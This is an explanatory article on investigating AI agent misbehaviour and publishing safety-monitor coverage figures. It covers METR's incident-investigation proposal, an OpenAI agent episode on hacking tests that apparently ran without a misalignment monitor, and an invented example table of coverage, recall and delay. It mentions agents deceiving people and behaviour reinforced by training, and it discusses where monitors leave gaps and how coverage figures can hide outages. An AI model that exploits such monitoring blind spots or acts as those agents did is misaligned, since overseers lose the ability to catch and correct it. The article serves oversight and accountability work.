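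More outside checks may follow. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### Finding the cause of a small incident

METR published a proposal on 28 July 2026 for responding to agent misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether they tried to deceive anyone. They would then look for the cause, such as training runs that rewarded the behaviour,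 and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

METR says a full investigation would require researchers to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower first inquiry to get basic facts out quickly.

The proposal concerns incidents that have already happened, but it can expose a monitoring gap before a worse incident occurs. An investigation of what OpenAI's agents did in May 2026 could have found that no misalignment monitor was running on the hacking tests, if the investigators had looked beyond the training runs where the behaviour began.

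The investigation covered less than METR had proposed. It focused on 7 to 13 July, and METR lists the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and OpenAI's planned fixes as out of scope. The evidence that training had reinforced the behaviour therefore comes from OpenAI's review of its own records.

### What a coverage figure has to state

A company that has run these checks can publish a meaningful figure. The outside estimate for OpenAI is a good start because it specifies a denominator (traffic from internal agents on models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5) and a date (21 July 2026 or earlier). But it counts traffic that was eligible for monitoring, so the monitor may have examined less, and it doesn't measure how much the monitor caught or how quickly.

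A fuller statement would need five parts, shown here for the invented company with 40 billion tokens a day:

| Part | What the company might publish |
|---|---|
| Denominator | The monitor received 35.7 of the 40 billion tokens our agents used, according to billing records (89%) |
| Date | 1 December 2026; the lowest day in the previous 90 was 84% |
| Exclusions | All evaluation runs, which used 4 billion tokens |
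| Recall | The monitor flagged 270 of 300 planted events (90%); for the weakest of ten kinds, 18 of 30 |
| Delay | Half of the flagged events reached a person within 20 minutes, and nine in ten within four hours |

The denominator of the coverage figure is the easiest part to distort, even by accident. If the company left out evaluation runs, coverage would rise from 89% to 99% although the monitor examined nothing more. A monthly average can also hide an outage, since a monitor that is off for three days in 30 still averages 90%. Long delays matter more than the typical delay, because an agent can do a lot of damage in four hours.

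Readers can multiply coverage by recall to estimate that the monitor flags about 80% of all problems (0.89 × 0.90), though the true share may be lower because of the listed exclusions. They would also want the false alarm rate.

An intruder could use a published list of unmonitored workloads to decide where to attack, and a model might come across the list in its training data or on the web. The company could instead publish the size and general type of each exclusion and give the full list to an auditor. Readers would then depend on the auditor, who would need the right to say publicly that a figure is wrong.
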